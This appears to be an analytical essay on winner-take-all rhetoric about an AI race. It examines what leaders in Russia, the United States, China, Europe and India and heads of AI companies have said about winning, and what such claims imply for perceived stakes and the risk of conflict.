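# Winner-Take-All Rhetoric about AI and the Perceived Stakes of Rivalry

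## What a winner-take-all claim about AI says

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told students that whoever became the leader in artificial intelligence (AI) would be "the ruler of the world", as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

A winner-take-all claim about AI is a claim that the first or leading power in the technology will gain lasting dominance and the others will get little or nothing. Politicians, officials and company heads have made many such claims, mostly about the United States and China. The claims are usually part of a race narrative, in which the two countries are competing to reach advanced AI and the order in which they reach it decides the outcome. "Advanced AI" in that narrative tends to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which is far more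 capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice.

It matters a great deal whether such claims are true, and perhaps even more whether governments believe them. A state that expects losing the AI race to mean being dominated by the winner has reason to accept risks that ordinary industrial competition would not justify.

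### Four assertions in one

Anyone who accepts Putin's sentence as a forecast of a race accepts at least four claims: that there is a finish line, some event or level of capability that decides the contest; that one party crosses it first; that its lead then lasts; and that the lead lets it make the others do as it wishes. The word "race" implies much of this, which can go unnoticed. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, found the metaphor unsatisfactory because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and even a decisive edge for the winner.

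A speaker can hold one of these assertions without the others. A health minister who tells parliament that AI will change medicine as much as antibiotics did is saying that AI matters greatly. She isn't implying that there will be a winner, since antibiotics changed medicine even in countries that discovered none of them. An industry minister who declares "we must lead in AI" does assume that countries can be ahead or behind, and that ahead is better. But he might say the same about shipbuilding, and he may expect the lead to change hands every few years. Only the claim that the leader in AI will rule and the rest will obey depends on all of the assertions.

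Someone can also consistently accept some parts of the claim and reject others. An engineer may think that AGI is a definite threshold, that an American laboratory will cross it first, and that a Chinese laboratory will follow four months later with no great effect on world politics. A lead can also last without giving the leader control over other countries. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, name extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest computer chips, as a field in which leads have held for decades. The dominant firm is Dutch, which gives the Netherlands some leverage but not that kind of control.

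Each assertion can also fail for its own reasons. The law professors Arbel and Tokson dispute that there is a finish line. They argue that the space race had one, putting a flag on the Moon, whereas military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities with no fixed endpoint. They also question whether a lead lasts, because knowledge leaks quickly. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first "reasoning" model, but releasing it in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

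The strongest argument that an AI race has a finish line and that the winner would keep its lead rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their own, better successors. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular together in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. These were that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. The third idea depends largely on the second, because rapid progress would turn a short lead into a large one. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace, and a faster takeoff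 would widen the gap.

But the rival in this example is still only six months behind. Once its own systems begin to improve themselves, it makes the same gains, and Arbel and Tokson expect it to catch up soon unless self-improvement brings exponential returns. Without such returns, the leader would have to use those six months to stop its rival. They conclude that a military "win" could last only if the winner conquered its competitor, destroyed its ability ever to do AI research, or threatened annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. If they are right, claiming that a lead will last implies a plan to do one of these things, which few people who speak of winning spell out.

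Converting AI into power is a further step. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report by Andrew Lohn for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats this as a chain. A country develops and deploys AI, which then has to provide a specific competitive advantage. That advantage may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. Policymakers also need a "theory of victory", an account of how the advantage leads to triumph against an adversary who is working to prevent it. The chain can break at any link. For example, an air force with far better targeting software gains little from it once the missiles run out.

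Even the full set of assertions does not imply that a country should race. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says American advocates of racing must also assume that domination by the United States would be good, that the country can achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and that pursuing it is still the best course once rivals have reacted. Advocates usually leave these assumptions implicit. Someone could believe that the leader in AI will rule, reject any one of these assumptions, and conclude that nobody should build the technology.

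### The prize, and what people take it to be

The prize in a competition between two states is *W* − *L*, where *W* is the winner's final position on some scale of security and wealth, and *L* is the loser's. On a scale of 0 to 100, the prize is 10 if the winner ends at 60 and the loser at 50, and 90 if they end at 95 and 5. A technology that raised both states to 95, whichever won, would be enormously important, but the prize would be zero. The prize can also be large purely because losing is terrible, so a government that does not want to dominate anyone may still have a lot at stake.

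Perceived stakes are how large a decision-maker believes the prize is, whatever its true size. Nobody can observe *W* and *L* in advance, least of all for a technology that does not yet exist. Leaders therefore act on estimates, and they may be confident in an estimate that is badly wrong.

The top of the scale is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage: a lead, in technology and in other respects, so large that its holder could attain "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a lead is large enough depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future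 attack. Mateusz describes lesser advantages. A state might be sure of winning a war but only with sizable losses, or might bargain from a stronger position and still have to compromise. Mateusz counts the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures for the United States, though it was far more powerful than its opponents.

First-mover advantage, the gain from arriving first, is a weaker and more common idea. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether this gain would be brief or lasting. Some people expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that others think catching up will become slower and costlier. The atomic bomb shows that timing matters too, because a head start is worth more to a state already fighting for its survival. Roggeveen observes that the Second World War would surely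 have turned out differently had the Soviet Union, Japan or Nazi Germany built the bomb first, whereas coming second, third or fourth made a less clear difference in the Cold War.

Fear of losing can lead to a preventive attack, which is the use of force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (Writers on AI often call this "pre-emptive", but strictly that word covers only a strike against an enemy who is about to attack.) The motive grows with the perceived stakes, because a state that expects to fall from 50 to 5 may prefer a dangerous fight today to waiting. Fear of losing can also contribute to a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, even if both want only protection. Suppose one country builds large data centres to protect its networks against hackers. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the same machines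 will also run attacks, so it builds its own, and the first country takes the new buildings as proof that it was right to worry.

### Three meanings of "winning"

People who agree that their country must win the AI race may mean different things by winning. One meaning is reaching AGI first. In 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel chartered by Congress, was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024).

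Winning can also mean having the world run on one's own technology. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said the aim was for most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. He said "the metric is market share", though he had only a tentative idea of how to measure it. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, would count it as winning if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global computing power in five years.

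The remaining sense is military superiority. A memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the memorandum's central argument, that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins".

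The four assertions fit some of these victories better than others. AGI is something like a finish line, although people disagree about where it lies. Market share has no finish line, and a country that loses by 80 to 20 still holds 20 percent of the market. A military race that continues for the foreseeable future has no finish line in view either, and the memorandum's reasoning calls for being faster every year rather than arriving first. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the US government as treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. That description fits the commission's proposal better than it fits Krishnan's metric.

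A country can be ahead in one sense and behind in another. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, estimates that the best Chinese models are two to three months behind the best American ones, but reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. (OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and its ranking covers only part of the world's use.) Military strength can also lag behind invention. Graylin says that certifying a model for national security work in the United States can take more than a year, and cites reports that planners of the recent Iran operations relied on a model 20 months old. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China, including the adoption of AI across the economy and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both sides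 should want to avoid. They warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest.

The meanings can also lead to opposite policies. Selling chips abroad spreads American technology, but chips that reach a competitor may bring it closer to AGI. Sacks acknowledged this tension when he called for balancing market share against keeping advanced semiconductors from adversaries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, suggests asking anyone who speaks of leading in AI which capabilities they mean, how large the lead would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage would become military domination.

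### Beliefs, realities and the effects of talk

If two governments believe that the prize is everything, that belief may affect how they behave in a crisis even if the prize is actually modest. Analysts disagree about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, but Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack. Practical limits may still restrain them. Rendall and colleagues also point out that a state might have no feasible way to eliminate a rival's AI programme, and that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. A leader who thinks the prize is immense can still hold back because an attack would fail, or because the retaliation would be worse than losing.

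Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race might be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since each country's faster investment looks aggressive to the other and sets off a security dilemma. Mateusz has the same worry about the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project. Advocates of racing tend to reply that China would race whatever the United States did, which would mean that the talk doesn't cause the race.

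The two questions need different evidence. For crises, the most useful cases are those in which a leader misjudged the prize, because when a leader judged it correctly, nobody can tell whether the belief or the fact drove the decision. Some historical cases fit, though none involve AGI. Experiments and war games can change what players believe without changing the facts, but the players risk nothing real. Formal models can show how large a perceived prize has to be before attacking looks better than waiting, but not what any actual leader perceives. For the effects of talk, the order of events matters: what Beijing was planning and spending before Washington spoke of a race, how Chinese officials understood the American statements, and which policies changed afterwards. Speeches, strategy documents and budgets can establish much of this. A budget increase after a speech is weak evidence by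 itself that the speech caused it, since the technology was improving all the while and may have prompted both.

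## What presidents and officials have said since 2017

People who repeat politicians' statements about AI often leave out part of them, and sometimes add a claim the speaker never made. Putin's remark to students in 2017 is an early example.

### Putin's lesson for schoolchildren

Putin spoke on 1 September, the first day of the Russian school year, at an event in Yaroslavl that organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch online. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives his opening remarks, which are mostly about choosing a career. He told the pupils that some countries had far larger populations and better technology than Russia, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

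The sentence about AI isn't in those opening remarks, so English readers know it from press reports. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes the version from the state-funded outlet RT, "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". The Associated Press translated it almost identically, and also reported that Putin thought it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". According to the news site GantNews, he said that if Russia became the leader it would share its technology with the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear technology. Russia mostly shares nuclear technology by building and fuelling power stations for foreign customers, so he may have meant selling AI technology rather than giving it away. Even so, the remarks together sound at least as much like a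 warning against domination as a plan for it.

The reports also added the idea of a breakthrough. The Associated Press began its story by saying that whoever "reaches a breakthrough" in AI would come to dominate the world, though the words it quoted mention only a leader. On the same day, AIwire's *Putin* (2017) changed this to whoever is "first to build" breakthrough AI. A leader is whoever is ahead at the moment, whereas being first to build something means crossing a finish line. That part of the winner-take-all claim came from the reporters' paraphrases, and it spread. Wang's *Putin*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, also opened with the breakthrough.

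Later writers tended to quote Putin's remark about "the ruler of the world" and omit his remark that nobody should have a monopoly. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* opened by describing the lesson as "tips on planetary domination". The scholarly article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with making AI prominent in international politics, and its opening quotation stops at "the ruler of the world". DIIS's *Inside the Russian digital domain*, from a Danish research institute, shortens the sentence further but adds that Russia was going to trail the leading states in AI. A country in that position has an interest in persuading others that nobody should have a monopoly.

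TASS, the state news agency, reported that Putin spoke about AI again on 30 May 2019, at a meeting in a Moscow school for software engineers. He said that if someone could gain a monopoly in AI the consequences were clear, "they will rule the world". This is a weaker claim than the one from 2017, because a monopoly shuts out rivals by definition, and many countries have led in a technology without having one. An account of the meeting posted by Tufts University blurs the difference by attributing to Putin the belief that any government with a big enough lead would gain unprecedented power, including military power. His practical message was about catching up. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) reports that he called for "technological sovereignty" and also for protecting intellectual property and civil rights, which it presents as surprising.

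At a later AI conference in Moscow, Putin named the West as the possible monopolist. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that he said the West should not be allowed to develop an AI monopoly and promised a much more ambitious Russian strategy.

### American officials and the language of winning

Under Joe Biden, American officials talked mainly about leading. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told a technology conference in Washington that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He was explaining a change in export controls, and his examples were advanced logic and memory chips, though people often quote the line as a statement about AI. He set no end point for the competition and did not say that a large enough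 lead would let America dictate to others.

Accepting the Democratic nomination for president in August 2024, Kamala Harris promised that America, not China, would win "the competition for the 21st century", in a sentence about space and AI. Taken literally, the phrase suggests a very long lead, but she was speaking to a cheering convention and did not explain it. Joe Biden said in his farewell address in January 2025 that America, not China, "must lead the world in the development of AI". In the same passage he called for safeguards, warning that AI could threaten people's rights, privacy and security.

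The new administration preferred the verb "win". Vice President JD Vance told heads of government and company executives in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories. People who repeat the line tend to omit his qualification that concerns about safety would not all disappear. Many European regulators were also in the audience, and he spent much of the speech complaining about their rules.

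Vance went further that May in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control if America paused and China did not. Few senior American officials have described losing in such extreme terms. But quoting only the word "enslaved" would leave out that Vance was asking a question and had just said he was unsure.

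On 23 July 2025, the day his administration published America's AI Action Plan, President Donald Trump told technology executives and officials that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it". He was announcing measures to build data centres faster and remove regulations, and he gave the race as his reason.

### Trump's statements in 2026

Trump told CNBC, in an interview reported on 3 July 2026, that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) presents this as a claim that the leading country would gain "a decisive global advantage", but those are the agency's words. Trump's own statement is almost circular, since being number one at the end of a race means winning it. He also said that America was "substantially number one", and credited his policy of letting companies build power stations for their data centres. Without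 it, he said, the country would be in last place. He wanted some guard rails on AI, but "as little as possible".

Trump used a shorter version in Ireland on 13 September. A day earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked Trump whether he agreed, he replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) points out that the AI industry had used the same argument for years to keep regulation away.

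Nine days later Trump took the line to the United Nations General Assembly. The speech lasted 37 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), and also covered Iran, Ukraine, Venezuela and Cuba. He reached AI near the end, during an attack on the UN itself. Griffing's *'Craven Hypocrites!' Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (2026) reports that Trump boasted of cutting the UN's budget, then attacked a proposed carbon tax on shipping, the International Criminal Court, the Human Rights Council and UNESCO. He turned next to AI, which he presented as another thing that international bodies must not be allowed to control, and said the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme for doing so.

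Trump then announced that American documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He called the technology amazing, "but we have to be careful". *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he likened critics of AI to people who had warned about global warming, which he regards as a hoax.

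Trump's sentence about winning was part of this argument against control. In *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, Innocent (2026) quotes him as starting with "whoever wins AI", then correcting himself to "whoever wins Superintelligence wins". Trump said America was leading China "by a lot" and that he would keep it that way. He would not "stifle growth" of something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", though the Department of Justice would watch it closely. The headline has him saying that the winner of the race will dominate the world, but he doesn't say this in any of the quoted remarks. The idea of domination came from the newspaper, whereas Putin himself had spoken of ruling the world in 2017.

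Trump's exact words at the UN are uncertain in places because accounts differ on some phrases. Kovac, for instance, reports that he rejected a "globalist scheme", while Griffing reports a "global" one. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official transcript that day and relied on wording that matched across independent reports.

Trump made the new name official on 29 September with an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Trump seems to have chosen the name late, since only days before the UN speech he had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme"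 and "supreme" intelligence. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The renaming makes Trump's sentence harder to interpret. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. If he meant that, "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" is a claim about a specific and perhaps decisive threshold. If he was using the word in the sense used in his order, it covers everything from chatbots to mail-sorting software, with no threshold to cross. The second reading is more likely, because he was explaining the new name and had just said "AI" in the same sentence. But an official in Beijing who read only a translation of that line could easily take it as a declaration that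 America is racing to build the kind of machine Bostrom wrote about.

### What Chinese leaders say

Xi Jinping made his best-known statement on AI on 31 October 2018, at a study session on the subject held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top group of about 25 leaders. State media published a summary of his remarks, not a transcript. According to the summary, Xi called AI a strategic technology that is leading a new technological revolution, and compared it to the goose at the head of a flock, pulling other industries along behind it. He said that developing AI quickly would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition, and that China should be in the front rank of research and hold the high ground in core technologies.

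Xi describes a competition and wants China to do well in it, but a country can have the initiative without a lasting lead, and more than one country can be in the front rank. Much of the summary of his remarks concerns ordinary economic uses such as manufacturing, health care and education, and he also asks for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Foreign accounts have often used his sentence about competition as proof that China is racing for supremacy, and some quote it without this context.

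The Politburo studied AI again on 25 April 2025. Xi told officials to face up to the gaps between China and the leaders in AI, redouble their efforts, and become self-reliant in chips and basic software. He called AI's risks and opportunities unprecedented and said the technology could be an international public good. Admitting to gaps makes sense when speaking to the officials who are supposed to close them. Trump, by contrast, told audiences in 2026 that America was ahead by a lot.

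When addressing international audiences, Chinese leaders mostly warn against dominance by others. Xi told the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 that AI should not be "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Premier Li Qiang told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Xi promoted the same organisation that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in South Korea. These speeches resemble Putin's remarks about monopoly and reflect a similar interest. China lagged in the most advanced chips and faced American export controls, so it stood to gain from a norm against withholding technology.

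Beijing also treats some American warnings about AI as moves in the competition. The News International cites Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, as saying that Chinese state media accused Amodei of following a "cold war playbook". Amodei had called for caution but also pressed for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also in Washington, says this link between safety and export controls has made China reluctant to discuss either one separately.

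In public, China's most senior leaders have chosen to speak of initiative, self-reliance and shared benefit, while Americans have spoken of winning. This doesn't show that Xi privately thinks the prize is small, because the published summaries pass through party editors, and a government that wants foreign customers and partners has good reason not to talk about ruling the world.

### Europe and India

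European leaders have tended to worry about having no say in the rules for AI. Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, told WIRED in March 2018 that a country had to take an active part in the AI revolution if it wanted to help write the rules. If Europe lost, others would decide how AI handles Europeans' privacy, which would be serious but much milder than being ruled by the winner.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, came close to rejecting the winner-take-all claim outright. Speaking in Paris on the same day as Vance, she disagreed with people who said Europe had come too late. She said the AI race was "far from over" because the frontier was constantly moving and global leadership was "still up for grabs". She still called it a race, but gave no reason to think the current leader would stay ahead. She was also announcing a plan to mobilise €200 billion of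 investment in AI, which would have been hard to defend if Europe had already lost.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who chaired that summit with Macron, hardly used the language of competition and did not name a winner. He said that AI was "writing the code for humanity in this century" and called for open-source systems and for poorer countries to have access.

### Who makes the strongest claim

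The table sorts the main statements by the four assertions that make up a winner-take-all claim. "Implied" means the speaker suggests the assertion without stating it.

| Speaker and date | There is a finish line | One party leads or wins | The lead lasts | The leader controls the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, September 2017 | No | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Putin, May 2019 | No | Only if someone gains a monopoly | Implied | Yes |
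| Xi, October 2018 | No | China should be in the front rank | Not stated | No |
| Sullivan, September 2022 | No | Yes | A goal of policy | No |
| Harris, August 2024 | Implied | Yes | Implied | No |
| Biden, January 2025 | No | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Vance, February 2025 | Implied | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Von der Leyen, February 2025 | No, the frontier keeps moving | Yes | Not so far | No |
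| Modi, February 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Vance, May 2025 | No | China might, if America paused | Implied | Yes, as a fear |
| Li, July 2025 | No | A few countries and companies might | Not stated | Others might be shut out |
| Trump, July 2026 | Implied | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trump, September 2026 | Implied | Yes | A goal of policy | Not stated |

No speaker in the table makes all four assertions in their own words. Putin in 2017 and Vance in May 2025 come closest to asserting that the leader would control everyone else, which matters most for the size of the prize. But Putin immediately said that this would be undesirable, and Vance was asking a question. Trump has repeated the claim most insistently in 2026, but he has never said in these remarks what the winner gets, so "Whoever wins AI wins" could refer to world domination or to selling the most chips.

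### What speeches reveal about beliefs

A politician may say that the stakes are enormous because he believes it. He may also say it because it is useful.

Leaders can use this rhetoric to rouse an audience at home. Putin was talking to teenagers about their careers when he said that AI would determine who rules the world, a claim that makes engineering sound exciting. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) describes a government lesson for grades 8 to 11, built on quotations from a then-recent speech in which Putin said that Russia must develop its own "sovereign" AI. It was the first time the government had changed course materials mid-term in response to a presidential speech.

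A speech can also warn a rival, or turn other countries against one. Putin's attack on a Western monopoly and Li's "exclusive game" both invite countries that own little of the technology to side with Moscow or Beijing. And a speech can justify a policy the speaker wants anyway. Trump tends to bring up the race when someone asks about regulation, or when he defends data centres that many Americans do not want near their homes. His two claims in September also fit together awkwardly. If America led by a lot, it could slow down a little without losing, which is roughly what Amodei was proposing. A president who feared losing the lead would have more reason to refuse to slow down, but would be less likely to boast about its size.

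Such statements are weak evidence of what a president believes. Suppose an observer sees a 50 percent chance that a president truly believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world. Suppose also that a president who believes this has a 90 percent chance of saying so publicly, and that one who doesn't, but wants to avoid regulating the industry, has a 75 percent chance. After hearing the president say it, the observer should raise the estimate only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.375), or about 55 percent, because a non-believer would probably have said it too.

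Evidence is much stronger when a non-believer would be unlikely to produce it. One example would be a secret order that accepts a serious risk of war to delay a rival's AI programme. If a believer would sign it with a probability of 30 percent and a non-believer with 3 percent, the same observer should raise the probability that the signer is a believer from 50 to about 91 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why historians prefer private minutes and decisions with serious downsides to public speeches.

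Trump said nearly the same thing to a television interviewer, to reporters at a golf course and to the General Assembly, which suggests that a speechwriter did not invent the line for one occasion, though politicians also repeat slogans because they work. His emphasis has also changed. dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations* records that at the UN a year earlier, in September 2025, he proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons and hoped that the UN could play "a constructive role". The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025) quotes him saying that AI could be "one of the great things ever" but also dangerous. Using AI to police weapons is different from letting an international body police AI, so he did not strictly contradict himself in 2026. But someone judging his view of the stakes from the 2025 speech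 alone would have expected him to be more cooperative.

Speeches can affect a rivalry even when the speaker is insincere. Foreign governments cannot be sure whether a president means what he says, and a cautious one may plan for the possibility that he does. The speaker may also find it harder to back down. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who make public commitments in a crisis are punished politically at home if they retreat, an effect he called audience costs. A president who has told voters that the winner of the AI race wins everything could face similar punishment for signing an agreement that lets China keep up. When Trump gave his answer in Doonbeg, Xi was due at the White House later that month, and they were likely to discuss AI.

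## What AI company leaders and investors have said

Several heads of AI companies and some of their investors have explained what the winner of the AI race would get, which Trump has never done. They have usually done so while asking the government for something.

### Who spread the race narrative

*When the Chips are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) is the fullest account of how companies used the idea. It traces the race narrative in the United States from 2017 to 2025 and examines who promoted it and which policies they wanted. Transformer's article, which one of the four wrote from the same research, draws on newspaper advertisements, white papers, testimony to Congress and submissions to government, and compares what people said about China with the policy they were seeking.

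In 2017, China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank soon compared competition over AI to the space race in a sponsored article. Companies then cited the race to argue against regulation, and military suppliers cited it to argue for bigger budgets. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. By 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was paying for a website which warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

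Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, which complicates this account. But they could want this without believing that the first country to have AGI will dominate the rest. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that he finds little of that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

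Research of this kind can establish that a firm paid for a website and what the website said, but not whether the people who paid believed it. A collection of statements about China also does not show how often the same lobbyists talked about jobs instead, or whether people with nothing to gain talked about China in the same way. Influence is hard to show too, because officials could have become alarmed by reading Beijing's plan for themselves. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article includes that foundation among those who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI.

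### Altman's two futures

As early as 2017, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could match it, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is unusually direct evidence about motive, because intelligence officers could investigate Altman's claim. It is still one official's opinion, and Altman may have believed a rumour.

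Sam Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that there were only two possible outcomes. Either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power, spy on their citizens and build better cyberweapons. He repeated, as a warning, Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He argued that winning depended on building data centres and power plants, protecting the technology from theft and getting other countries to join the American side. He did not identify a point at which the contest would end.

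In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, at a hearing where politicians of both parties talked about beating China, he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. The submission cited rivalry with China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

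### How a short lead is supposed to become a lasting one

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has explained more carefully than most how winning would work. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is largely about curing diseases and ending poverty, but in one part he proposes an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the research institute RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, securing its own supply of chips and keeping them from its rivals. Once it had military superiority, it would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for supporting democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off accepting than facing a stronger opponent.

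The prize Amodei describes is therefore very large, but the losers can have some of it if they change their politics. This offer would do little for the Chinese Communist Party, which could hardly accept liberal democracy and stay in power. Ordinary Chinese people might end up richer under the entente than they are now, but the party's leaders would lose almost everything, and they decide how China responds.

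In a January 2025 essay on export controls, written after DeepSeek's new models had startled American investors, Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best AI, at least for a while. He said they might turn this temporary lead into a durable one, because AI can help build better AI, but that it was unclear whether the lead would last. His language elsewhere tended to be firmer. In another passage of the essay, quoted by ChinaTalk, he called export controls "even more existentially important" than a week before. A few weeks earlier, in *The Wall Street Journal*, Amodei (2025) had told the incoming Trump administration that it could establish "a historic advantage" for the free world.

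Anthropic's leaders usually describe winning the AI race as a way to avoid disaster. Amodei said in a statement after the February 2025 Paris summit that democracies must lead so that authoritarian countries could not use AI "to establish global military dominance". Jack Clark, a co-founder, told a House committee that June that AI from authoritarian countries would inevitably be "imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. Clark (2025) also said that winning the race was necessary but not enough, because the technology carried risks of its own.

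Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most complete case that the AI race has a decisive finish line in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected recursive self-improvement to compress many years of progress into one or two and give the leader an advantage that was above all military. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition destroyed Iraq's army while losing very few soldiers. "The free world's very survival is at stake", he wrote (quoted in Transformer), and he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. He also thought a lead of two years, rather than two months, would make AI safer by giving the leading country time to spend some months on precautions. But he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to wake up to AGI, so by his own account China had barely begun to compete.

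### Contractors, an investor and Meta

Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI training-data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee, according to Transformer, that the country that brings new technology into its armed forces fastest and most effectively wins. By that reasoning, victory in war depends on military adoption, so inventing AGI first would not be enough. The advertisement does not reflect his whole view, though. Within two months he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and the researcher Dan Hendrycks. The paper warned that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke rivals to sabotage it.

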